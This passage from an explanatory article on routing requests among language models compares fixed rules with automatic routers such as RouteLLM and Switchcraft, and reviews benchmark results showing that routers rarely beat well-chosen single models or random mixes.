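| Similarity router, higher threshold | $4.89 | 82 | 48.2% |
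| Similarity router, lower threshold | $3.89 | 82 | 46.8% |
| Complexity rule, tuned | $3.89 | 71 | 41.5% |
| Complexity rule, default settings | $2.05 | 76 | 39.8% |
| Shuffled control | $3.78 | 68 | 39.2% |
| Cheap model for everything | $0.25 | 81 | 43.7% |

The similarity router and the tuned rule both saved about 58%, but the router answered 82 of the 90 checkable questions and the rule answered 71. The rule's win rate was only 2.3 points above the shuffled control's, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to +4.8, so the rule may have been no better than the control. Sending everything to the cheap model, the simplest policy in the table, beat the rule on both measures at about a sixteenth of the cost.

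The rule failed because its score didn't predict when the cheap model would do worse than the flagship. LiteLLM measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a prompt where the cheap model's answer was worse as more complex than one where its answer was good enough. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The rule's AUC was 0.524. On chat prompts it was 0.420, so the prompts the cheap model handled badly tended to be scored as slightly simpler. No cut-off on the score did better than assuming that the cheap model would always be good enough.

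The shuffled control was a weak test of the similarity router. Both versions of the rule sent most prompts to the middle model, which was worse than the cheap one, and the control did the same. A fairer control would choose at random between the cheap model and the flagship. At a cost of $3.89, it would send about 40% of prompts to the flagship and on average get 81 of the 90 questions right, with a win rate of 46.2%. The similarity router got 82 right, with a win rate of 46.8%. At the higher threshold, its win rate is 1.3 points above that of the random control. Most of the router's advantage seems to come from avoiding a bad model, and only a little, if any, from telling easy prompts from hard ones.

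LiteLLM lists several limits of its test, which covers one company's models, one set of prompts and one judge. The judge contradicted itself on 32% of pairs when the order of the two answers was reversed, and LiteLLM counted these as ties, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. Nobody ran the code the models wrote. LiteLLM also says the results may not apply to models with different capabilities, since each Gemini model could at least attempt every request.

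Lee and LiteLLM don't really contradict each other. LiteLLM used a rule that estimated how hard a prompt was from its wording, and assumed that a more expensive model would do better on it. Lee measured and recorded which model did best on each type of task. The router Perez withdrew also sorted prompts by complexity, so its failure fits the same pattern.

### When a fixed rule is good enough

A fixed rule suits an application whose requests fall into a few stable types, preferably ones the calling code can tell apart without reading the text. An email program with one function for sorting messages and another for drafting replies needs no classifier. A general chat box, such as Anuma's, has to infer the type from the message, and every misclassified message goes to the wrong model.

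The developer also needs to have tested the models on each type, counting thinking tokens in the cost, and checked the finished rule on requests not used to choose it. LiteLLM would have dropped its middle model after such a test. The developer needs to repeat this work when models or prices change. Names like "sonnet" in Claude Code point to newer versions over time, so a rule that uses one can behave differently without anyone editing it. Naming the exact version avoids this.

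Rules are also easy to audit. If a customer complains about an answer, the developer can look up which line of the rule applied and change it. For a company that has to explain its decisions, this may matter more than a few extra correct answers.

Fixed rules work poorly when difficulty varies a lot within a task type. In Lee's test, using one model per task type left eight solvable questions unsolved, seven of them coding problems. "Coding" covers both renaming a variable and tracking down Eisele's duplicate orders, and a rule based only on task type can't tell them apart, so doing better requires judging the individual request.

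## How an automatic router predicts which model will succeed

An automatic router makes that judgement one request at a time. It reads the request, estimates how likely each model in its pool is to succeed, weighs those chances against what each model would cost, and sends the request to one of them. (Other systems let a cheap model try first and then check its work.)

### Weighing success against cost

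Most routers apply some version of one rule. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, state it in terms of how much the user is willing to pay for a good answer. For each model, the router works out

- chance of success × worth of a success − cost

and it chooses the model with the highest value.

A nearest-neighbour router is the simplest kind to follow. It keeps a record of past requests and of how each model did on them. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar ones on record and uses each model's success rate on those as its estimate. Suppose that among the ten most similar requests, the weak model succeeded on 7 and the strong model on 9. If a correct answer is worth V dollars, the values are

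- weak model: 0.7 × V − $0.10
- strong model: 0.9 × V − $0.50

The strong model adds 0.2 × V in expected value and $0.40 in cost, so it is worth using only if V, the value of a correct answer, is more than $2. The strong model also became cheaper overall when a repair cost more than $2, because avoiding a repair is one way a correct answer can have value.

The choice depends on how the two models performed on the ten neighbours. If the weak model had also succeeded on nine, the strong model would never be worth paying for. If the weak model had succeeded on only three, the strong model would be worth paying for whenever a correct answer was worth more than 67 cents.

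Many developers don't know what a correct answer is worth to them, but they can still use this rule. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) derives the same rule for a developer who wants the lowest average cost that keeps average quality above some target. V is then the value at which the router just meets the target, and the developer can find it by trying different values on past requests.

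The cost in the rule must also be predicted, since nobody knows beforehand how many thinking tokens a model will use. Hu and colleagues approximated the cost with the price per token, which can rank models in the wrong order by cost. Estimating the chance of success is harder, and routers differ most in how they do it.

### Four ways to estimate the chance of success

Nearest-neighbour routers measure how similar two requests are using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The training data is a set of past requests on which somebody has run and scored every model in the pool. The router needs no further training, and *Federate the Router* (2026) points out that a developer can add a new model by updating the records. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found that a well-tuned router of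 this kind matched or beat much more elaborate ones. Its weak point is that requests with similar wording can differ in difficulty. For example, two requests to build a website can read alike when one needs a simple personal page and the other a complicated application. Results from a small number of neighbours are also noisy. If one model succeeds on nine of ten similar requests and another succeeds on seven, the difference could easily be luck.

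Trained classifiers learn from the same kind of scored record. A developer trains a small neural network on many requests, each labeled with the models that succeeded on it, to predict success from the text. Many of these routers start from an *encoder* such as BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write any, so a prediction takes milliseconds. The network can pick up patterns that no single past request shows. But its outputs are predictions for particular models, so the developer normally has to retrain it when the pool changes.

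Other routers learn from human preferences. People vote for the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the router learns to predict which model's answer would win. Votes work for requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a speech, and public websites collect them in large numbers. But a vote doesn't show whether the losing answer was good enough. If both answers were good enough and the strong model's was slightly better written, the router still learns to pay for the strong model.

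The fourth option is to ask a language model to choose the model. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tried three prompts for coding tasks. The simplest lists eight models in order of cost, describes what each is good at, and asks for the name of one model and a reason. The second adds three example tasks with every model's score on them, and the third adds each model's past scores on different kinds of work. The simplest version needs no training data, but the router has little information beyond the descriptions, and every request needs an extra model call. Agarwal and colleagues rejected this approach because it was 100 to 500 times slower than a small classifier and not meaningfully more accurate.

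Some recent routers combine these methods. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) has a model answer a fixed set of questions about the request, such as how much reasoning it needs, and feeds the probabilities of its answers to a small trained router. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a short analysis of the abilities a request calls for, then looks up the 30 past requests with the most similar analyses, which addresses the problem of the two websites. On a sample of RouterBench, Hu and colleagues' collection of test questions, VDAR-Router scored 74.1%, compared with 77.2% for the large model, at 38% of the large model's cost. That figure covers only the models that answered and excludes the cost of the analyses.

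### Thresholds and calibration

With two models, the rule is a threshold. In the running example, the strong model costs $0.40 more, so the router should choose it when it raises the chance of success by more than $0.40 ÷ V, where V is the value of a correct answer. That threshold is 40 percentage points if a correct answer is worth $1, 10 points if it is worth $4, and 4 points if it is worth $10. A developer who wants to spend less can raise the threshold so that the router sends fewer requests to the strong model. This requires no retraining because the predictions stay the same.

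Many systems use a simpler rule and pick the cheapest model whose chance of success clears a fixed bar. The two rules can lead to different choices. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with two types of request. On the first, the cheap model has a 79% chance of a good answer and the expensive one 80%. On the second, the chances are 81% and 100%. With a bar of 80%, the router uses the expensive model on the first type, for a gain of one percentage point, and the cheap model on the second, where the expensive one would have gained 19 points. At the running example's prices, the expensive model is worth using on the first type only if a correct answer is worth more than $40, and on the second if it is worth more than about $2.11. A fixed bar is easier to explain, though, and it suits a developer who needs some minimum reliability on every request.

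Both rules treat the router's scores as probabilities, but raw scores usually aren't. A classifier might give a score of 0.8 to requests that the model gets right only 65% of the time, and a router that multiplied that score by a sum of money would overestimate the model's value. *Calibration* corrects the scores so that a score of 0.8 means the model succeeds on 80% of those requests. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to actual results, using requests the classifier wasn't trained on.

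A router needs calibrated predictions, but it also needs to rank requests by difficulty, which LiteLLM's complexity rule could not do. In the running example, a router that predicted 70% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one on every request would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send every request to the same model. Elbakoury and colleagues work through a similar case in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the developer wants 98% accuracy. If the router can't tell requests apart, it has to send 89% of them to the expensive model, which saves only about 11% even when that model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one.

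### Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM

*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) describes one of two routers first released in 2024 that influenced much of the later work. Ding, Mallick and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the probability that a small model's answer would be at least as good as a large model's, using an automatic quality score instead of human judges. When the small model rarely matched the large one, they also counted its answer as good enough if it scored within a set margin of the large model's. The router sent a request to the small model if the predicted probability was above a threshold, which a developer could change while the system was running.

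Llama-2 13B, an open-weight model, did as well as GPT-3.5-turbo on about 20% of the requests. The router sent it 22% of requests, and quality fell by less than 1%. More evenly matched pairs of models allowed larger savings, with up to 40% fewer calls to the large model and no loss of quality.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The roughly 80,000 votes covered so many models that any given pair met in fewer than 0.1% of them. The researchers therefore sorted the models into ten tiers and trained routers to predict whether a model from the top two tiers would beat one from the third. They built four routers, from a simple similarity-weighted ranking to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Each sent a request to the strong model if that model's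 predicted chance of winning was above a threshold.

Their announcement reported that, compared with using only GPT-4, routing between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B cut costs by over 85% on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. The savings were 45% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 35% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

On MT Bench, reaching "95% of GPT-4's performance" meant closing only half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 9.3 out of 10, and 95% of that is 8.8, so Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score. A random mix reaches 8.8 by sending half the requests to GPT-4. The table gives the share of requests that had to go to GPT-4 to close half the gap, so lower is better.

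| Test | Random mix | Best router, votes only | Best router, extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Routers trained on votes alone did little or no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how different the test questions were from what people type into Chatbot Arena. Adding about 1,500 labelled questions from MMLU itself improved results on that test. Adding 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700 to produce, improved results on GSM8K and MT Bench. So a developer can make a router like this work, but probably needs examples that resemble the application's own requests. The routers transferred well to other pairs of models without retraining, although Ong and colleagues reported this only for MT Bench.

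RouteLLM's routers did worse in later tests. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) gave them questions that a weak model answers as well as a strong one, such as sums with a single arithmetic operation and beginners' programming exercises. The matrix factorisation router, which had performed best on MT Bench, sent all of these to GPT-4o, but only 20% of MT Bench's writing questions. It seems to have learned that maths and code are hard subjects, but not which requests within them are hard. If so, it works like a fixed rule based on task type, but costs more.

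Tang and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they tested a RouteLLM router on their RouterBench sample. It mostly picked cheap, weak models and scored 43.5%, far below the large model's 77.2%, although at about 2% of the cost. Its results were identical under both cost settings, so they apparently never adjusted its threshold, and a different threshold might have done much better. The problem extends beyond RouteLLM, since *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers couldn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

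### Switchcraft

Agarwal and colleagues designed their router, Switchcraft, for agents that call tools. It chooses a model before each of the agent's model calls, so it has to be quick. Its classifier is DistilBERT, an encoder with 67 million parameters that reads at most 512 tokens, and nearly all decisions take under 17 milliseconds.

Switchcraft fits an agent's conversation into 512 tokens. It always includes the user's latest message, then adds the names and parameters of the available tools, without their descriptions, and as many earlier messages as will fit, starting with the most recent. It also adds the length of the request, the number of tools and the number of turns. Simply cutting off the text at 512 tokens lowered accuracy by only half a point on average, because most requests in the test were short.

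Agarwal and colleagues collected training data by running about 99,000 requests from five public collections through eight models, from GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5-nano and the open-weight Qwen-3.5-9B. A program compared every tool call with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Running the models cost about $2,300. They trained the classifier on 80% of the requests to produce a score for each model, and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

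When a request arrives, Switchcraft turns the eight scores into calibrated probabilities, using a separate Platt curve for each model so that 90% means the same thing for all of them. It then estimates the chance that every model will fail. If that chance is high enough, it abstains, calling no model and handing the request back to the agent. The agent can ask the user to clarify or try the most expensive model anyway.

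Otherwise, Switchcraft picks the cheapest model with at least a 90% chance of success. If no model reaches 90%, it picks the one most likely to succeed. It compares prices using each model's average cost to answer the collected requests, which accounts for models that use a lot of thinking tokens. Agarwal and colleagues chose the 90% threshold by testing different values on held-back requests, looking for the highest accuracy within a cost budget.

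The table shows results on the 9,746 test requests. An abstention counts as a wrong answer and costs nothing.

| Strategy | Correct | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat (best single model) | 75.6% | $6,620 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.3% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67.8% | $290 |
| Nearest neighbours (ten) | 76.5% | $3,000 |
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2,750 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $400 |

Switchcraft got more calls right than the best single model and cost 59% less. Its lead was a modest 2.6 points, but when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 20 different random splits of the data, the smallest lead was 1.4 points.

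The random router in the Switchcraft evaluation chose evenly among all eight models, including a very poor one, so it was easy to beat. A harder control is a random mix that sends 28% of requests to GPT-5.3-chat and the rest to GPT-5-mini. This mix would cost the same as Switchcraft and get about 73.2% right. Switchcraft beats that by five percentage points, so it clearly has some skill at telling requests apart.

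Agarwal and colleagues also report a figure of 86.4%, which gives Switchcraft credit for abstaining on requests that no model could answer. These made up 14.3% of the test, and Switchcraft abstained on 57% of them and on only 1% of the others. Abstaining is useful to a developer, but the single models had no chance to do it, so 78.3% against 75.6% is the fairer comparison. The router also saves money without abstaining, getting 77.9% right for $2,560.

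Calibration and the choice of threshold made the most difference in the final stage. With raw scores and a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier got only 73.3% right, less than GPT-5.3-chat alone, though it cost just $1,160. Changing the cost budget had a similar effect. A larger budget gave 79.7% accuracy and cost 34% less than GPT-5.3-chat, while a smaller one gave 76.7% and cost 70% less.

### A data set kept out of training

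A router may do well on familiar data because it has learned the quirks of that data, so Agarwal and colleagues kept a sixth collection, Glaive, out of training and tuning. On its 83,814 requests, three versions of Switchcraft, each with a different encoder, scored between 89.4% and 89.9%, counting correct abstentions. The best single model, GPT-5.4, scored 88.5%. Switchcraft cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.3-chat and a seventh as much as GPT-5.4.

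This is good evidence that the savings carry over to new data, but weaker evidence that the accuracy does. Glaive is easy, and on 74% of its requests all eight models were right. GPT-5-nano, which received 74% of Switchcraft's traffic, would have scored 87% by itself. The nearest-neighbour router did as well as Switchcraft. About a quarter of Glaive's records also repeat text from one of the training collections, although on the rest Switchcraft still matched the best single model at less than a quarter of the cost. Abstention caught only 2.8% of the impossible requests, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend recalibrating it on a small labelled sample of any new workload.

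New models are a bigger problem than new data. Switchcraft can't send requests to a model it wasn't trained on, and its pool is already out of date. GPT-6 Luna, which isn't in the pool, was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than Switchcraft but cost 6.6 times less. Each extra correct call from the router therefore costs about five cents. That may be worth paying, but a developer who switched to Luna would get most of the savings with no router to maintain. Adding Luna to the pool would probably be better, since it was the cheapest correct model for almost a third of requests, but the router would have to be retrained.

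### Why tool calls suit a router

A tool call has a right answer that software can check. If a user asks an agent to buy 150 shares, the call must name the right function, the right stock, "buy" and 150. A program can mark thousands of such calls as right or wrong for almost nothing. For chat, Ong and colleagues needed human votes or GPT-4's judgments, and LiteLLM's judge often gave conflicting verdicts. Cleaner labels give the classifier a clearer target. Most models also get the same result when they repeat a call, so one run per model is usually enough to label the call.

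However, a router has to be trained on the kind of request it will handle. An earlier Microsoft router with the same design was trained mostly on chat, and its tool-call accuracy was 5.3 percentage points lower than Switchcraft's with the same pool of models. Developers can run separate routers for chat and tool use, because a request that involves tools includes a list of them and is easy to identify.

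Even when a task has a strict answer, the checker needs to accept equivalent versions of it. An agent that calculates sales tax for three cities can make the three calls in any order, and "IL" is as good as "Illinois". An existing checker rejected many such equivalents and marked only 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's calls as correct across five collections. Agarwal and colleagues' improved checker marked 86% as correct. A router trained on the first checker's labels would have learned which models wrote their answers in the format that checker accepted.

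Accuracy on single calls is also an imperfect measure of whether a model can finish a task. Most of the test gave the model a conversation in which every earlier step was correct, but a working agent has to continue from its own mistakes and can sometimes recover from them. For a small part of the test, Agarwal and colleagues could run the calls in a simulated environment and let the model continue until it finished its turn. Switchcraft succeeded on 72.7% of these turns, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77.3% but cost 3.8 times as much. GPT-5.4 had been worse than GPT-5.3-chat at single calls, so a router trained to get each call right may undervalue the models that are best at recovering.

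## How routers compare with one good model, and why their accuracy levels off

Switchcraft got more tool calls right than the best single model, but the team that built it also designed the test. Independent benchmarks run many routers on the same requests, usually with the same pool of models. In these benchmarks, the best routers typically beat the best single model by only a few points, and many routers don't beat it at all. Routers with very different designs end up with almost the same accuracy.

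### Ten routers on one set of questions

For *LLMRouterBench*, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory collected and graded answers from 33 models to questions from 21 data sets. They report more than 400,000 answers, though their tables add up to about 391,000. They could then test a router by looking up whether the model it picked had answered correctly. They trained most of the routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%, using five different random splits.

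In the first test, the pool was 20 open-weight models of similar size, with seven to nine billion parameters each, and cost didn't count.

| Strategy | Average accuracy on 15 data sets |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the 20 models | 48.8% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each data set | 73.1% |
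| Oracle | 91.6% |

Four of the five routers beat Qwen3-8B by two to four points. Avengers did as well as MODEL-SAT, which has about 14 billion trainable parameters, even though Avengers trains no neural network and only sorts questions into clusters of similar text.

The second-last row shows the results of a rule that sends each question to the best model for the data set it came from. The routers came close to this rule's accuracy but fell far short of the oracle's, which suggests that they mostly learned to distinguish maths, code and general knowledge. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, Avengers got 24.6% right and EmbedLLM 23.2%.

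The second test used 13 larger models with very different prices. GPT-5 was the best single model, and several routers chose only between it and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. The last column shows what a random mix of those two would score at the same cost.

| Strategy | Accuracy on 10 data sets | Cost | Random mix at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B for everything | 55.7% | $7 | |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $19 | 56.8% |
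| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 | 60.2% |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87 | 62.7% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, dearer setting | 68.6% | $124 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $126 | |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $23 | |

Avengers-Pro and RouteLLM both beat GPT-5 for less money and beat the random mix by about three points. Hybrid LLM barely beat the mix, and FrugalGPT, which tries the cheap model first, did slightly worse than the mix.

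On eight of the ten data sets, RouteLLM's accuracy was within about half a point of GPT-5's. It gained only on the other two, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and ArenaHard (difficult user requests). On both, Qwen3-235B beats GPT-5 on average, so a fixed rule that sent those two sets to Qwen3-235B would have achieved much of the same gain.

### OpenRouter's automatic setting

*LLMRouterBench* also tested a commercial product, OpenRouter's "auto" setting, and reports that it scored 24.7% below GPT-5. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because OpenRouter's covers nine data sets and GPT-5's covers ten. On the same nine, GPT-5 still scored almost 16 points higher, with 65.6% for $107 against OpenRouter's 49.7% for $82. Qwen3-235B scored 57.6% on those sets for $3. Picking one of the 13 models at random would have scored 55.0% for about half OpenRouter's cost.

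OpenRouter chose from its own pool, not from the benchmark's 13 models. As of December 1, 2025, that pool included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with much older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It didn't include Qwen3-235B. The poor result therefore reflects both the router and its pool, and it applies to a version that is now a year old.

RouterArena, another benchmark, has the same problem by design. It compares complete routing systems on about 8,400 prompts, and each system uses its own models. This is a sensible way to test a product a customer might buy, but it can't show whether a product did well because it chose well or because it had better models to choose from. The published results also don't show which model got which prompt right, so nobody can use the benchmark to develop a new router.

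### Commercial routers against a random mix

A more recent test separates the two. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in late August. They gave each router 800 questions in eight categories, including coding, maths, office work and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They recorded which model each router picked, then generated and graded the answers themselves, so that the same prices and grading applied to every router.

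Their control was a random mix of two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same cost as the router under test. LiteLLM's shuffled control contained a poor model and was easy to beat, but this one contained only good models. The table shows one or two settings for each router.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random mix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 |
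| Nadir, two tiers | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 |
| Azure, quality setting | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 |
| Not Diamond, quality setting | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 |
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $43 | 76.1% | −5.5 |
| Azure, balanced setting | $16 | 72.8% | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond, cost setting | $23 | 72.5% | −8.8 |
| OrcaRouter | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 |

None of the 14 settings beat the random mix, and 13 were worse by more than the margin of error. The remaining one, vLLM's router, had an advantage because it was fitted on training questions from the same sources as the test.

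This is largely because, of the two models in the control, Opus 5 was only 1.6 points more accurate than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which cost 96% less. Based on the published figures, Gemini 3.7 Flash alone would have answered about 81% of the questions correctly for roughly $6 per thousand. No commercial setting was more accurate, and the one that matched it cost $120 per thousand.

The control benefits from hindsight, because Wang and colleagues picked the pair after seeing how 26 models performed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had also come out less than two weeks before the test, so some of the routers couldn't yet choose it. But the routers still didn't beat the control when it was restricted to models that each of them could use. The test also used only English benchmark questions, ran each model once per question and gave the routers no information about available tools. OpenRouter's setting classifies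 the request and then picks from the models its users called most for such tasks in the past seven days, rather than predicting quality.

### The plateau

Academic evidence suggests a general limit on routers, beyond any flaws in particular products. In June 2026, Lu, Zhang and colleagues at Rice University and Amazon tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks for *The Routing Plateau*. The methods covered nearly every family of router, from nearest neighbours and trained classifiers to methods that rank models in pairs. The team combined them with six encoders and tuned each combination separately.

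The table shows results when cost doesn't count. Nine-by-30k is a benchmark the team built itself, with about 31,000 questions and nine recent models.

| Benchmark | Best method | Nearest neighbours | Spread of top five (points) | Best method's gap to the oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 | 30.5 |
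| R2-Bench | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 | 11.1 |

The top five methods differ by 0.22 points on average, with no statistically significant difference between any two. The figures in the table are averages over encoders, but even the best combination of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

Plain nearest-neighbour search ranked in the top three on every benchmark. This confirms, on a much larger scale, Li's finding that such routers are hard to beat. A new method that beats only a carelessly tuned nearest-neighbour router probably isn't an improvement.

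Routers also gain little over a single model on some of these benchmarks. On RouterBench, one of the weaker methods scored exactly 80.27% with four of the six encoders, as it would if it sent every question to the same model. The best of the 21 methods scored 80.39%.

Lu and colleagues also scored routers on Nine-by-30k using a weighted combination of accuracy and cost, with four different weights. The top five were again almost tied, differing by 0.18 points on average.

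### Why different routers get stuck at the same place

Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are better on average, but very little about which model will succeed on a particular request. The averages are enough for a router to reach the accuracy plateau, but getting past it requires predicting which model will succeed on each request.

Suppose that, in the running example, the weak model succeeds on every task the strong model gets wrong. The strong model then fails on 10% of tasks, the weak model fails on a different 30%, and both succeed on the other 60%. A router that has only the models' average scores sends every task to the strong model and scores 90%.

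To be more accurate than the strong model alone, the router has to send the weak model tasks that only the weak model can do. But for every such task, there are three that only the strong model can do. A sign in the text that the strong model will fail is therefore useful only if it is more than three times as common in the first kind of task as in the second. If it is only twice as common, acting on it lowers accuracy, so the router should ignore it.

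Several of the team's measurements fit this explanation. The team called a request hard if at most about 30% of the models in the pool got it right (or at most three models, in a small pool). Hard requests made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Routers chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on hard requests as on easy ones. They also chose much the same models for hard requests as for all requests, picking the best overall model far more often than any other. Correct answers to hard requests were spread much more evenly across the pool.

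Training a router improved little on using nearest neighbours. Routers can be compared by how often they score a model that answers correctly above one that doesn't, where chance is 50%. On Nine-by-30k, the nearest-neighbour router did this 66.5% of the time, and 11 other routers ranged from 63.7% to 66.7%.

Two routers on the plateau could choose different models for up to 70% of requests and still score almost the same. Disagreement was greatest on SPROUT, where exactly one of the two chosen models was right in only about 10% of the disagreements. In those cases, the two routers picked the correct model almost equally often. In most of the other disagreements, both models were right or both were wrong, so the choice didn't affect accuracy, though it could affect cost.

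### More data and bigger encoders

Lu and colleagues tested whether better training would improve the routers. They expanded the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, each answered by all nine models, which gave about 2.8 million graded answers. They also tripled the size of the encoder and fine-tuned it for routing, whereas most of the earlier routers had used an encoder with fixed weights. The table shows how these changes affected the average accuracy of eight routers, which started at 68.1%.

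| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 |
| More data | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With extra data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning, the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router matched their average of 69.4% with the same extra data and larger encoder but no fine-tuning.

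Wang and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they trained a model to predict how difficult a question is. It ranked questions fairly well when the training data covered the same categories as the test, but only slightly better than chance on categories it had never seen. Ten times more training data didn't help it rank questions within an unfamiliar data set.

Both teams suspect that the request doesn't contain enough information. A question can look routine until a model tries to answer it, and it's rarely clear from a bug report how hard the bug will be to fix. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers some evidence from an attempt, such as part of a model's answer or its confidence.

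### Routers with favourite models

A router that learns mostly how models perform on average will favour certain models. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied this effect in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, an earlier version of which called it "routing collapse". As they gradually raised the amount a router could spend per request on RouterBench, which has 11 models, several routers ended up sending nearly every request to GPT-4, the most expensive model. With the same budget, the oracle used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

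Most of the extra money these routers spent did not buy better answers. On about 95% of RouterBench requests, two or more affordable models with different prices gave equally good answers, and training a router only on quality does not teach it to choose the cheaper one.

If the routers were merely uncertain, they would pick the more expensive model in about half of ties. Lai and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour router picked it 79% of the time, one that ranked models in pairs 82%, and one that predicted scores directly 98%. They then split each router's scores into a fixed average for each model and a part that varied with the request. The rates rose to between 93% and 99% with only the averages, and fell to between 46% and 49%, close to chance, with only the part that varied. This is good independent evidence that the averages drive routers' choices.

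Their remedy is a router called EquiRouter. During training, it learns to rank the better model higher when quality differs, and the cheaper model higher when quality is the same. It matched the strongest model's accuracy for 11% less on RouterBench, and for 5% to 22% less on three other benchmarks. Five of the seven existing routers they tried on RouterBench never matched the strongest model at any budget. But EquiRouter doesn't predict success any better than the existing routers. Its peak accuracy on RouterBench was no higher than theirs, and in Lu and colleagues' comparison its accuracy leveled off with the rest.

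Routers can also learn to send almost every request to the cheapest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes three versions of a router trained on data in which the smallest Gemma 4 model was the right choice for 79.3% of requests. All three learned to choose it almost every time and so scored 79.3%. Removing the features that describe a request's length, or using only those features, made no difference. In the same study, choosing the smallest model so often left the routers 8 points below the oracle on everyday instructions, 28 on the knowledge test MMLU and 44 on medical exam questions.

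*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes the levelling-off to noise in the training labels, which usually record one attempt by each model at each question. Its router learns from each model's success rate on a cluster of similar questions, and it reportedly beats competing routers in maths, coding and inference. A nearest-neighbour router does much the same averaging over similar questions, which may be why that simple method is so hard to beat.

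### Difficulty blindness and length reversal

Routers may also have little reason to account for how hard a question is. Wang and colleagues call routing that ignores difficulty "difficulty blindness". They defined a question's difficulty as the share of their 26 models that failed it, and measured whether harder questions went to stronger models on a scale from −1 (always to weaker models) to +1 (always to stronger ones). No commercial setting scored above +0.20.

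Part of the cause is the way researchers and companies score routers, which is by accuracy for a given cost. To see why this doesn't reward sending the hardest questions to the strongest model, suppose that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that a standard formula of this kind, the Rasch model, fits their data well. For one illustrative pair of models, it gives these chances:

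| Question | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Middling | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Very hard | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

The strong model helps most on questions of middling difficulty. At the running example's prices, it costs 40 cents more per task, or about 87 cents for each additional correct answer on middling questions and about $10 on very hard ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. When they sent a fifth of their questions to Opus 5 and the rest to a small open-weight model, choosing the second-hardest fifth gave 6.3 points more accuracy than choosing the hardest.

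They think users would still want the strongest model to attempt the hardest questions, though they admit this is a judgement, and they propose a scoring method that rewards it. Failing to separate the easy questions from the middling ones is a flaw in a router, but ignoring the very hardest isn't necessarily one, because a developer who only counts correct answers has no reason to pay for a stronger model's failures.

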